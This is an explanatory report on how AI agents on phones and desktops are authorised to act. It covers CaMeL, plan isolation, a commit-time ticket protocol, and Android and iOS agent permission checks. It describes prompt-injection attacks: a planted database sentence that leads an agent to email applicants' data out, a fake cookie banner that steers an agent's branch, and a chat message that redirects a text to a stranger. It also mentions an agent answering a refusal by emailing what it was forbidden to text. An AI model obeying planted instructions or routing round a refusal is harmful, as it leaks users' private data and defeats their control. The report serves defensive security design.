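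Agents also complete fewer tasks under this guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 multi-step professional tasks in which a coordinating agent hands work to four specialised agents. When each agent ran CaMeL, the completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Tasks fail partly because the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output without having seen any. The team had to add a description of every tool's output format before the agents performed reasonably.

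On a separate set of attack tests, CaMeL cut the average success rate of prompt injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the set even without CaMeL, so these tests cannot show how much CaMeL would help it against a more determined attacker.

All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, the user wanted a summary of job applications sent to a colleague. One agent fetched the applications from a database, and a coordinating agent wrote the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, including a sentence that an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Every agent was running CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this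 by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing a tool's output. No attack in the set then succeeded, but task completion in the earlier benchmark fell by about another 3 points. A phone assistant that passes a chat summary to another company's agent would need the same separation, and both companies would have to support it.

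Plan isolation requires longer plans with more branches when agents operate screens, because these agents normally look at the screen before each step and an isolated planner cannot see it. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write branches in advance for expected situations. While the plan runs, a quarantined vision model detects whether, for example, a cookie banner is visible and locates its button. The resulting plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in a benchmark where agents call labelled functions.

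In the paper's test on desktop tasks, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks without isolation. With isolation, it completed 31 of those 109 (28%) in a single attempt. The paper's headline figure of 57% counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. That is a reasonable measure of whether a workable plan exists, but an agent sending Ana a message gets only one attempt. The planner's ability affected the results most, so newer models may lose less performance under isolation.

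An attacker can also influence which planned branch the agent runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie banners, so they put a fake banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. As defences, they tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying structure and asking a second model to verify the result, but versions of the attack got past both.

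CaMeL's interpreter is a much better enforcement point than a model's judgement, but it is still part of the agent software, so the operating system would accept a call from a part of the app that bypassed the interpreter. Plan isolation also doesn't prevent the planner's own mistakes. If the planner wrongly infers that the user wants a non-refundable booking, the interpreter will carry out that plan. But as Foerster and colleagues note, a person can inspect and approve a fixed plan before the agent acts.

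### What an approval has to name

Suppose the phone shows the user the proposed message, "Home at 7.15", and he approves it. The message might go out a few milliseconds later, or an hour later if he is in a tunnel, and the action that takes place then may not be the one he approved. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes a similar case, in which a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message already waiting in a queue.

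Saltzer and Schroeder have a word, "prescript", for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. The judgement is of little use if it can attach to something else. To prevent this, an approval has to name five things:

- The actor, meaning the agent app and the task it is working on. Otherwise another app, or another task in the same agent, could use the approval.
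- The target, which here is the messaging app and the account it will send from.
- The parameters, including the actual phone number and the exact text.
- The route by which the action will reach the target.
- The current state that the decision depended on, such as the number stored under Ana's name.

If any of these changes before the effect, the approval has to fail.

An approval includes the route because different routes can have different results, even if the user presumably doesn't care whether the agent calls a function or taps a button. The messaging app's function might send the text to Ana alone, while typing the same text on whichever screen is open might send it to the whole group. An approval that covered "the message" by any route would allow both.

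Checking the approval only when the user gives it leaves a gap before the action takes effect, so commit-time authorisation checks it again when the effect becomes final. This requires an enforcement point next to the effect, because a component further away could approve an action but not control what happened to it on the way.

### Prepare, commit and receipt

Zhu and Wang (2026) turn these requirements into a protocol in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*. They consider an agent that can act on a computer through the graphical interface, typed commands, a programming interface, scripts, or servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

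Before the agent runs, whoever deploys the system lists the effects that need protection and traces each one back to every entry point that can cause it. This produces a graph of routes from entry points to sinks, the components that make the effects final. A program then removes the authorisation check from the graph and tests whether any entry point can still reach its sink. If one can, the check can be bypassed and the deployment fails. A computer can therefore test for complete mediation, at least for the routes on the list.

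Each route through which the agent can request an action has a translator that converts the request into a canonical effect, which has the same ten fields for every route. The fields include the person or program responsible, the operation, the resource, the recipient, the content, the purpose and the sink. The translator rejects a request missing any field. It must also fill in all defaults during translation, because a default that took effect later could change what the approval covered.

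A broker outside the agent then prepares the action. It compares the canonical effect with what the user has granted and checks what the agent has already done, because reading a confidential document and messaging an outsider may each be acceptable alone but not one after the other. If the action passes, the broker reads the current state from an authoritative source and issues a ticket tied to the actor, task, request, route, sink, canonical effect, grant, state and history of earlier effects. The broker ties the ticket to these largely through digests, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes.

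At commit, the system translates the request and reads the state again, then compares the results with the ticket. It also checks that the grant has not expired. If everything matches, it uses up the ticket and triggers the effect in one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between. If anything does not match, the system denies the action before it has any effect. If the agent presents the ticket on a different route, the system cancels the ticket, and the agent has to prepare the action again for the new route.

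The sink then returns a receipt that links the effect to the ticket and to the state before and after. The protocol reports success only if the receipt is valid. If the receipt is missing, the result is "indeterminate" rather than "denied", because the effect may already have taken place. An agent that took the missing receipt for a failure might send the message again. To prevent this, all tickets for the same request share a key, and once one commits, the others stop working.

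An authorised action can also produce new authority. If the user lets an agent order a guest key for the front door, the approval covers the order, but the key might also open the garage. In a companion paper, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose quarantining resources acquired this way until a separate check has established what they permit.

### When the recipient changes after approval

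In the group-chat example, the user has approved "Home at 7.15" for Ana's number through the messaging app's send function. The recipient could then change in several ways:

- The agent reads a new chat message claiming that Ana has changed her phone, and it submits the new number. The canonical effect now has a different recipient, so it does not match the ticket and the system denies the action.
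- The agent still submits "Ana", but another process has replaced the number in her contact entry. The request is the same as before, but the state is not, so the recheck at commit fails. This works only if the recorded state includes the contact entry.
- The send function is slow to respond, so the agent opens the messaging app and taps Send on whatever conversation is showing. The ticket is for the function, so the system cancels it.

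In all three cases, the agent can ask again, and the user can look at the new number and decide. If Ana really does have a new phone, the user only has to answer one more question.

None of this helps if the number was already wrong when the user approved. If the agent had taken the false number from the chat beforehand and the phone displayed only "Ana", the ticket would protect the attacker's number from any change. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their protocol preserves a grant without establishing that the person understood it, so the phone's display matters as much as the ticket's contents.

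### The test and its limits

Zhu and Wang built a reference implementation with 12 kinds of effect, such as sending a message or deleting a document, and five interfaces for each, making 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the software, producing 3,464 traces. Of these, 960 ended in a commit, 2,312 in a denial, and 192 in a commit after the agent had switched route and prepared the action again. Every trace matched the result its scenario specified. In another 168 tests, they interfered with an action at or around the commit, for example by changing the state or losing the receipt, and the protocol again behaved as intended.

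They also worked out how many of the scenarios simpler sets of checks would handle correctly:

| Checks in place | Scenarios handled correctly, out of 1,732 |
|---|---|
| A guard on the graphical interface only | 576 (33%) |
| A check for changed state only | 672 (39%) |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 1,440 (83%) |
| The full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

The shared policy is the most informative row because a careful developer might build roughly that first. It failed in 292 scenarios. The agent switched route after approval in 96, the state changed in another 96, and the agent combined permitted steps into a forbidden disclosure in the remaining 100.

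The percentages depend on how many scenarios of each type Zhu and Wang chose to include, so they are not estimates of how often the checks would fail in use. The perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its own specification. No model chose the actions, and no outside attacker tried to bypass the checks. The code and traces are not public, so other researchers cannot yet repeat the tests.

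The protocol's most important limit is that it protects only the routes on the list. Zhu and Wang state that their proofs don't cover routes the deployer overlooked, and that if somebody finds one, the deployer has to draw up a new version of the list. They mention mobile interfaces and deep links (links that open an app at a particular screen) only as a possible extension.

Several parts of this would be harder on a phone. In the reference implementation, an action on the graphical interface comes with the name of a registered button and a form with labelled fields. A simulated tap on a phone has only a position, so either the target app would have to report what the tap would do, or the operating system would have to refuse simulated taps for the effects it wants to protect. The target app would also have to recheck the ticket and return a receipt, and its developer may have no reason to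 support this. Installing or updating an app can also add routes, so somebody would have to keep the list of routes current on each phone.

An operating system could plausibly put one check on most of the routes to Ana, because it carries the function calls, simulated taps, accessibility presses, quick replies and links. It does not control a call from the agent company's servers to the messaging company's, because that call never passes through the phone. On that route, only the messaging company could refuse to send the text without a valid ticket.

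## What Android and iOS check before an agent acts

The checks on Android and iOS depend on how an agent acts. Android has one set for functions that apps expose to agents, another for agents that operate apps through the screen, and a third, much older set for accessibility services. iOS offers outside developers only an equivalent of the first set. In the group chat, a check protects the user only if it treats the message to Ana differently from the message to the stranger.

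### A function call on Android

AppFunctions is Android's framework for functions that apps expose to agents. Suppose the messaging app exposes a "Send Message" function and the agent wants to use it to text Ana. *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an unsigned guide to Android's source code, quotes much of the code involved. The call goes through seven steps:

1. Android establishes who is calling. It attaches the calling app's name and the time to the request, and checks that the process making the call belongs to that app.
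2. If an employer manages the phone, Android applies the employer's policy, which can forbid the call.
3. Android checks that the agent holds a permission called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS and is on an allowlist of approved agents.
4. Android looks up whether this agent has access to this target app.
5. Android checks that the function is enabled. The messaging app can switch its own functions on and off, for example when nobody is signed in.
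6. Android connects to the messaging app and passes on the request, along with the agent's name and signing certificate.
7. When the function has finished, Android adds an entry to an access history.

The first five steps give the same result for Ana and for the stranger, because the agent, the target app and the function are the same in both cases. Only the recipient and the text differ, and none of these steps checks either against anything the user has decided.

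The permission in step 3 is broad. It lets an app "perform actions on behalf of users inside of applications", according to a comment in the copy of the code kept by e Foundation, which develops a variant of Android. The allowlist limits which agents can use the permission when the newer access controls are on; otherwise, only privileged system apps can hold it, which in practice means apps that came with the phone.

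For step 4, Android stores a set of flags for each pair of agent and target app. One flag records that the system granted access in advance. Two record that a developer tool or some other mechanism granted or denied it, and two record that the user granted or denied it. If the system granted access in advance and nobody has denied it, a call can go through without any decision by the user.

Android does not ask the user about the individual call, but leaves that to the agent or the target app. The target app is in a fairly good position to ask, since Google's interface gives it the name of the calling app. A messaging app, for example, could save the text as a draft and let the user press Send. But the app cannot tell from the request whether the user has already agreed. The request has an optional field where the agent can state that the call came from a user's query, a scheduled task or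 something else. For the stranger's message, the agent could enter "user query" and be right in a sense, since the conversation began with one.

An agent finds functions by searching an index, and Google's *AppFunctionManager* cautions developers that an app update can change a function's description between the search and the call. The agent could therefore choose a function by its old description and run the new version.

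### Consent for a session

Version 37.2 of Android's developer interface adds a way to ask for the user's consent before the calls begin. Google's *AppInteractionManager* describes a session that an agent creates for a list of target apps. If the session needs consent, Android gives the agent a consent screen to open. Google's *AppInteractionSession* explains that a session can last for a whole conversation, so the agent doesn't have to ask again when it uses the same app twice. The session ends when the agent closes it or when it reaches a maximum lifetime, which the reference does not specify.

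This saves the user from repeated questions, but it does little to stop the request planted in the group chat. The user approves the messaging app because he wants to text Ana. The agent then reads the planted request and messages the stranger under the same consent, because a session limits which apps the agent can use and for how long, but not whom it can write to.

An agent can also ask to add target apps to an open session, according to Google's *AppInteractionSession.UpdateParams*. Unless Android asks the user again at that point, his approval of a messaging app could give the agent access to the lock maker's app.

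Many users may not see a consent screen. A developer has to declare that an app supports user control of agent access. Otherwise, Android gives the calling agent "always allow" access when the app is installed. Google does this to keep existing apps working, but the default is presumably temporary, because Google says a future release will ignore the declaration.

He can still withdraw that access. The new version has settings screens that list every agent, the apps an agent can use, the agents that can use an app, or one agent's access to one app. These controls are useful to someone who knows that the access exists.

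### Which parts have shipped

Android 16 introduced the basic call and the switch for enabling functions. Android 17, released in stable form on 16 June 2026 according to Android Authority, let agents search for functions and let running apps register them. Google's *Android 17 is Here* still described Gemini's connection to AppFunctions as a private preview with trusted testers. That refers to the general programme for outside apps, since Gemini could already use some functions, such as searching Samsung's photo gallery.

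Session consent came later. Google's *API Diff Specification* (2026), generated on 28 August, lists the session classes among the additions in version 37.2. Google's release notes say that Android 17 QPR2 includes a minor revision of the developer interface, so the classes very probably reached users in that update. Bonggolto (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 is here*, reported the update's stable release on 10 November.

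*Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google published the code on 4 December, the first full release of Android's source since June. Phones had been running the update for more than three weeks before outsiders could read its full source. Reading the code is the main way for outsiders to find out whether a consent screen can be skipped.

### What the access history leaves out

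The access history from step 7 has columns for the agent, the target app, the type of interaction, the time and the duration. It also stores an identifier that groups related calls and a link to the conversation that led to them. The guide to Android's source lists no column for the function, the recipient or the text.

After the attack in the group chat, the history would contain two entries a few seconds apart, both for the same agent and messaging app. The user could see that the agent had used the app twice when he expected one message, though reading a chat and replying to it might take two calls anyway. To find out what happened, he would have to open the messaging app or follow the link to the conversation, which might not give a full account.

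Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* announces that the Privacy Dashboard will soon show which AI assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. This would help users notice if an assistant had used an app it had no reason to use, but it would not help much if the assistant sent the wrong message through the app the user intended.

### Operating an app through its screen

Computer Control, Android's framework for UI automation, gives an agent access to everything on an app's screen, so Android limits more strictly which apps may use it. *Add ComputerControl access to VirtualDeviceManager*, Ramin's change to Android's code, restricts it to apps that hold a special permission, which Android grants only to apps signed with certificates the system already recognises.

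Google's *VirtualDeviceManager*, updated in September 2026, sets further conditions. The agent must be the phone's current assistant and appear on Google's latest list of approved agents. Each target app must be on an allowlist and not on a denylist, and the user must have opted in to letting that agent automate that app. Phone makers may remove target apps but not add them. Whoever controls the list of agents also decides which companies can offer this kind of assistant, and the European Union has issued an order on this matter.

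According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the agent then starts a session by asking to automate up to six apps, which it uses one after another. Android allows only one session at a time. The request triggers a system dialog asking for the user's permission, so the agent can't choose whether to show one. In Android's code from early 2026, the user could allow the session, refuse it, or always allow such sessions, in which case the dialog would not appear again.

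If the user agrees, the agent operates the target apps on a virtual display, separate from the one the user is looking at. Code from early 2026 kept Android's own permission dialogs off this display, so an agent could not press Allow for itself.

A virtual display isolates only what appears on the screen. The apps on it use their existing local data, so the agent works in the user's real accounts. If it orders a ride, the user is charged for a real ride.

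Within the session, Android can prevent the agent from opening an app outside the permitted set. If the lock maker's app is not on the allowlist, or the user has not opted in to it, the planted request cannot unlock the front door by this route. But if the messaging app is permitted, the check does not stop the agent from sending the home address to the stranger, because the message to Ana and the message to the stranger are both a series of taps in the same app.

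### How the list of apps became stricter

Android's limit on which apps an agent could open was once much looser. Komsiyski's *Allow launching applications not pre-declared in ComputerControlSession* describes a change that let an agent open apps it had not named when the session began. If the agent tried to open one, Android added it to the permitted set. According to a comment in e Foundation's copy of the code, Android allowed this because users at the time gave general consent, not consent for particular apps.

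Under that version, a user who had approved a session for ordering a taxi had in effect approved automation of the messaging app too. Komsiyski said the change was temporary and would last until Android had consent for each app. Google's September requirements include such consent, so the plan seems to have been carried out, though phone makers may not all follow them.

An agent may still have different permissions for the same app under AppFunctions and Computer Control. In the early 2026 code, the two frameworks stored the user's consent in different places, so a user could block the agent from calling the messaging app's functions and still have given it permission to operate the app by tapping. This falls short of complete mediation. The new settings use a general term, "app interaction access", which suggests that Google might combine the two, though its reference connects the new sessions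 only to function calls.

### Watching and taking over

Google says users can watch an automated task in a live view and take control at any point. While Gemini is working, a notification chip stays at the top of the screen, and the user cannot dismiss it. Gemini can also hand control back to the user, for example to confirm a transaction.

These features make an agent's mistakes easier to notice, but they are not enforcement points, because the agent acts whether or not anyone is watching. People delegate a task so they can do something else in the meantime. A user who opens the live view ten seconds after the agent has sent his address will learn of it too late to stop it.

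If the agent hands control to the user before the decisive step, the user performs that step himself. This works only if the agent recognises the step. If it mistakes a button that places an order for one that shows a summary, it may place the order without handing over.

### A locked phone

An agent cannot start a Computer Control session while the phone is locked, which prevents someone who finds a locked phone from setting an agent to work on it. In e Foundation's copy of the code, a request made while the phone is locked fails with its own error, separate from the one for a user's refusal.

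The check confirms that the phone was unlocked when the session began, but not who was holding it. Once the session is running, it treats all actions the same. In the group chat, the owner has just made a request, so his phone is unlocked and the check passes.

Google may be planning to relax the rule. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reports that text found in July in an Android system app describes a form of screen automation that would work "even if the screen is locked". The user would first pair a trusted app with the device by entering a PIN. The code is unreleased, and Google may change or drop it. If it shipped in this form, the user would no longer have to be present at the start of each task, because a pairing made weeks earlier would be enough.

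### Gemini's promise to ask before buying

Neither framework has a step for confirming purchases, so any confirmation has to come from the agent or the target app. Google wrote in February 2026 that Gemini was designed to alert users before completing sensitive tasks such as a purchase. In a later security post, Google described Gemini as "designed to require user confirmation before making purchases". This is a firmer commitment, because an alert can appear without stopping the purchase.

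Google's help page for screen automation nevertheless warns that Gemini might make purchases without the user's permission. This warning is compatible with the earlier statement, because "designed to" describes an intention rather than what may happen in practice. The two statements suggest that the confirmation depends on Gemini recognising a purchase when it reaches one. If Android held back every payment until the user approved it, Google would have much less reason for the warning.

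Agents can find it hard to recognise a purchase, because a button marked "Continue" may open a new page in one app and place the order in another, and a free trial may begin charging later. Text on the screen can also mislead the agent, as Wu and colleagues found with several research frameworks. Android cannot correct such an error, because it receives only a tap on a permitted app.

How much the confirmation protects users depends on the share of attempted purchases for which Gemini requests it, and neither post gives that figure. The promise also covers only purchases, so it doesn't apply to sending a home address to a stranger. The February wording might cover that as a sensitive task, but Gemini would have to classify it as one after reading the text containing the instruction to send it.

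Google also says in its security post that it is building new safeguards against prompt injection into Android for when Gemini acts on the user's behalf. It compares them with the protections in Chrome's automatic browsing feature but does not explain how they work. They could be additional detectors, or they could be checks on actions, which would be a bigger change.

### App Intents and Siri

Apple's developer documentation describes two relevant controls for App Intents, Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions. The developer of the target app decides whether to use them.

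The first is an authentication policy, which the developer attaches to an action in advance. It can let the action run on a locked device, require the user to authenticate, or require authentication on the device where the action will run. The system enforces the policy before the app's code for the action starts. A lock maker could therefore ensure that Siri never opens the front door from a locked phone, even if Siri's model selects that action.

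The second is a request for confirmation, which the app makes while carrying out the action. The system shows the user what is about to happen and waits. If the user agrees, the app's code continues, and if not, the code receives an error and would normally stop. A messaging app could use this to display Ana's number and the text after the model has filled in the parameters and before anything is sent.

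Responsibility is therefore split between Apple and the app's developer. Apple's system enforces the authentication policy and displays the confirmation, but the developer chooses the policy and decides whether to request a confirmation. The app's code must also stop when the user declines. A careless developer could leave out the confirmation or put it after the step that needed it.

This goes further than AppFunctions because it gives the target app a standard way to ask the user to confirm a specific action with its actual parameters. The confirmation also happens outside the model that read the group chat, so even if a planted instruction led Siri to propose the message to the stranger, it could not make the messaging app skip its confirmation.

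The authentication policy has the same weakness as Android's rule about locked phones because it checks the state of the device. A user who asks Siri to read a chat will usually have unlocked the phone already, so an unlock command that came from the chat could pass the check. Also requiring confirmation would let the user refuse.

Both controls existed before iOS 27, and the rebuilt Siri may add confirmations of its own. In an example from Business Today, Siri presents a calendar entry for approval, but the example does not show whether Apple's system or the calendar app requires this. There is little experience with other developers' apps because their connections to Siri AI have not yet reached customers.

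### Accessibility services

Before Computer Control, agents had to use tools built for other purposes to operate other apps on Android. According to Android Authority, an early Google prototype recorded the screen with one Android interface and sent its input through the accessibility interface. Google later built Computer Control as a standard replacement for this approach.

The accessibility route remains open to other developers and has far fewer checks. Once the user has switched a service on, Android does not restrict it to a list of permitted apps, a separate display or a temporary session. Nor does Android require approval for individual actions, because a screen reader that needed approval for every press would be useless to the people who depend on it.

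The approved assistant works under tight limits, while an agent the user installs from elsewhere can get broader access through a single switch. Developers who cannot get onto Google's list have an incentive to use that broader access, so restricting Computer Control may lead some of them to do the same thing in a riskier way.

Google has begun to restrict which apps can use accessibility permissions. Advanced Protection, an optional Android security mode, now removes them from apps that are not labelled as accessibility tools, according to Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections*. This would stop many agents from operating other apps, but only on phones whose owners have turned the mode on. Owners can also pause the mode for three hours, according to Google's *4 new updates in the Android 17 December release*, so a scammer might talk someone into doing so.

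Android also checks for suspicious behaviour, such as an app abusing its accessibility permissions, opening itself in the background or changing its icon. Google can send new detection rules to phones as threats emerge. These checks may well catch malware, but a legitimate agent misled by a chat message need not do any of these things.

### Permissions around the edges

Some changes in Android 17 affect agents indirectly. For example, Google now makes many apps wait three hours to access text messages containing one-time codes, by which time the codes have normally expired. Assistant apps, the default messaging app and companion apps for connected devices are exempt. The exemption lets an assistant fill in a code for the user, but an agent misled by a planted message could also read the code.

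To send commands straight to a device in the home, apps built for Android 17 now need either permission to communicate over the local network or a system screen on which the user picks the device. The permission belongs to the same group as other permissions for nearby devices, so Android does not ask again if the user has already granted one of those. Someone who let an agent app connect to headphones might therefore have given it network access to the door lock as well, although the lock would still have to accept any command.

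The picker shows how Android can do better, because the user chooses one device and that choice determines what the app can reach. Android 17 has a similar screen for contacts, which gives an app temporary access to the details the user selects, such as one person's phone number. An agent given only Ana's number could not look up anyone else's. It could still text a number it found in the chat, because the picker controls what the agent reads from the address book and doesn't restrict the messaging app's send function.

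### The checks compared

Android looks up standing grants each time an agent makes a call. The table lists these grants under "once" because somebody made the decision only once.

| Route | Once | Per session | Per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppFunctions | Permission and place on the agent allowlist; access to the target app, by default without asking the user if the app has not adopted user control | From version 37.2, the user's consent to a list of target apps where Android requires it | Caller's identity, employer's policy and whether the function is enabled; any check on the recipient or content is up to the agent or target app |
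| Computer Control | Recognised certificate and approved agent; approved target app; the user's opt-in for that app and agent | Unlocked phone at the start; at most six target apps; the user's consent unless already given | Whether the app is permitted; any confirmation of what a tap will do is up to the agent or target app |
| App Intents | The developer's choice of authentication policy | No separate check | The authentication policy, enforced by the system; a confirmation if the target app requests one |
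| Accessibility service | The user's switch in settings; with Advanced Protection on, the label of an accessibility tool | None | None by the system, apart from monitoring for suspicious behaviour |

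## When to ask the user and how much one approval may cover

Android can request consent for a session, and an iOS app can request confirmation of one action. Designers still have to decide how often to ask the user and how many later actions one approval should cover. Broad approvals mean fewer questions but cover actions the user never considered, while narrow approvals can produce so many questions that people stop reading them.

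### Four breadths of approval

An approval covers a set of actions for some period. For agents, there are four main breadths:

| Breadth | What it covers | When it ends | In the group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | A class of functions or data | When the user withdraws it | The agent may send texts to anyone, today or next year |
| Session | Particular apps, for any purpose | When the conversation or a time limit ends | The agent may use the messaging app this evening |
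| Task | The actions that one request needs | When the agent finishes the task | The agent may read this chat and write to Ana |
| Single action | One action with its exact parameters | When the action takes effect | "Home at 7.15" may go to Ana's number |

The standing and session approvals don't stop the agent from sending the home address to the stranger. The task approval does, if some component has correctly worked out what the task requires. The single-action approval doesn't depend on that inference because the user has seen the number and the text, but the agent has to ask the user every time.

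Products tend towards extremes in how they handle permissions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve any of these actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. The researchers also assessed 21 research proposals against three aims: little effort for the user, formally defined policies, and enforcement by fixed code instead of a model's judgement. Every proposal addressed at least one aim, but none fully achieved all three.

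A refusal, like an approval, can be narrow or broad. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If a user refuses to let an agent text his address to a stranger, an agent that interprets this narrowly might email it instead. A refusal should therefore rule out every way of achieving the same effect, even though an approval should allow only one.

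### When the user's own gesture grants access

In 2012, Roesner and others proposed user-driven access control, which avoids asking the user a separate question. The operating system places its own button inside an app, for example to take a photo. Pressing the button takes the photo and gives the app access to the camera for that purpose. The user grants access by doing something they would have done anyway, so there is no dialog to click through. Android's screens for picking one contact or one nearby device work on a similar principle.

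A button press shows what the user wants only if a person made it and could see what it would do. An agent that operates the screen can press the same button without anyone deciding to. The operating system delivers the presses and can tell where they came from, so it could refuse simulated presses on these buttons. The user would then have to press them, which is reasonable for sending a message the agent has prepared but less reasonable for a task with dozens of steps.

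The alternative is to treat the user's request to the agent as the gesture that grants access. A request such as "Tell Ana when I'll be home" is deliberate, and nobody else in the chat can make it for the user. But a camera button has a fixed meaning, whereas a model has to interpret a request, so access depends on an interpretation the user may not see.

### Permissions derived from the task

The prototype that Cai and colleagues built, AgentSentry, makes this interpretation a separate step. When the user gives a command, an interpreter turns it into a structured description of the task. A policy engine then uses templates, written in advance, to produce rules of the form

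(agent, resource, operation, context) → allow or deny

The context ties each rule to one task, and the rule expires when that task ends. For example, when a user wants to register for an app, a rule lets the agent read email from the app's domain for a short time. A checkpoint intercepts every action and denies any without a matching rule, which is how the prototype stopped the agent from forwarding mail.

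As in plan isolation, the rules come from the user's command, so an attacker's email cannot influence them. However, the demonstration used a correct policy, and Cai and colleagues report no test in which the interpreter or the policy engine made a mistake. The user will probably notice if a policy is too narrow, because it blocks something the task needs, but may not notice if it is too broad and lets the attack through. For a request as loose as "sort out whatever they need", a template might let the agent write to anyone in the chat, including an attacker. The checkpoint would enforce this policy, just as it would enforce one that named the wrong Ana and block a message to the right one.

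The agent may also need to change its plan. Suppose Ana's number no longer works and the agent proposes emailing her instead. Somebody has to extend the policy to allow this, and the agent requesting the extension has now read the chat. This is a good time to ask the user, because the original command no longer settles what the agent may do.

Another option is to show the user the plan or the policy before work begins. People may look at plans more carefully than at single steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may have rejected many of those plans because they were poor rather than dangerous, so the figures do not show that people would spot a harmful step. A single approval at the start may also not satisfy users.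 In a study of 48 people that Salerno and colleagues summarise, participants preferred confirmations during a task to one at the end.

### Declared permissions and leased permissions

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tool, whereas Cai and colleagues start from the user's task. It covers MCP servers on desktop computers. A server's developer lists the capabilities the server needs in a manifest, much as an Android developer declares an app's permissions. The user then limits each capability to a specific resource, such as one folder or one web address. The server runs in a container that blocks everything else.

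The team used a model to write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. Most developers did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is about 17 of the 21 manifests on which a developer gave a clear verdict. In a more detailed check of 48 servers, the model's decisions matched a person's in 787 of 816 cases. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the model left out a capability that the person had included, and in the other 6 it added one. Most of the errors would therefore have stopped a server from working rather than given it too much access.

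AgentBound blocked attacks that needed an undeclared file or address. It could not stop a poisoned tool description that told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the agent could redirect them with a tool it was allowed to use. The message to the stranger is the same kind of attack, and preventing it would require limiting "send messages" to Ana's number.

Permissions could also vary while the agent works. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving an agent a small baseline of authority and letting it borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan expires automatically. In their example settings, an agent can hold a permission to read for 60 minutes and a permission to write for 20. Loans draw on a budget that refills over time, and when the budget runs out, the agent loses everything above the baseline.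 The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administration), and h rises when the agent keeps asking. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is access to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to either send data outside or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of these three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third, and this restriction lasts for the rest of the session, even if the agent has given back the permissions.

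The group chat is private and other people write in it, so under this rule, reading it brings in both sensitive data and untrusted input. Any outgoing message would then complete the combination. The system would stop the address from reaching the stranger, but it would also stop "Home at 7.15" from reaching Ana. Parkinson and colleagues accept that some legitimate work will need the owner to approve an exception each time. Much of what a phone assistant does is read and answer messages, so those exceptions could be very common.

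Parkinson and colleagues chose their simulation's settings to illustrate the proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how agents or owners would respond. A budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but it cannot stop the agent from disclosing an address, which takes only a second. They conclude that any authority whose misuse can't be undone should be off limits or need approval at each use.

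### How people respond to prompts

All of these designs leave some decisions to the user, so their value depends on how people respond to permission requests. Early evidence from Android was discouraging. A 2012 study by Felt and others found that few users paid attention to the permission screens shown at installation or understood them, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Wijesekera and others studied permissions in everyday use in 2015. Salerno and colleagues describe research on Android as finding limited attention and understanding, and preferences that depended on the context.

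With agents, people approve nearly everything. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high rate is not a problem in itself, because most of the requests are presumably harmless. The question is whether people notice the harmful ones, which three studies have tested:

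| Study | Participants | How they were asked | Unwanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Ordinary prompts in a coding session, one of them dangerous | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 | About all 18 actions in a simulated day | 59.6% |
| Yan | 44 | About 10 actions picked by a model | 53.9% |
| Yan | 35 | According to rules they had set themselves | 39.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | Short description of the action | 45.0% |
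| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | Exact parameters added | 56.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | Original instructions and full history added | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | Same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 75.8% |

Anthropic's testers did far worse than the others. Their situation was also the closest to real use, because they saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. By contrast, 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study went beyond the user's request, and half of those in Hossain and colleagues' study broke the user's instructions. Anthropic's testers also became less attentive during the session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an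 automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

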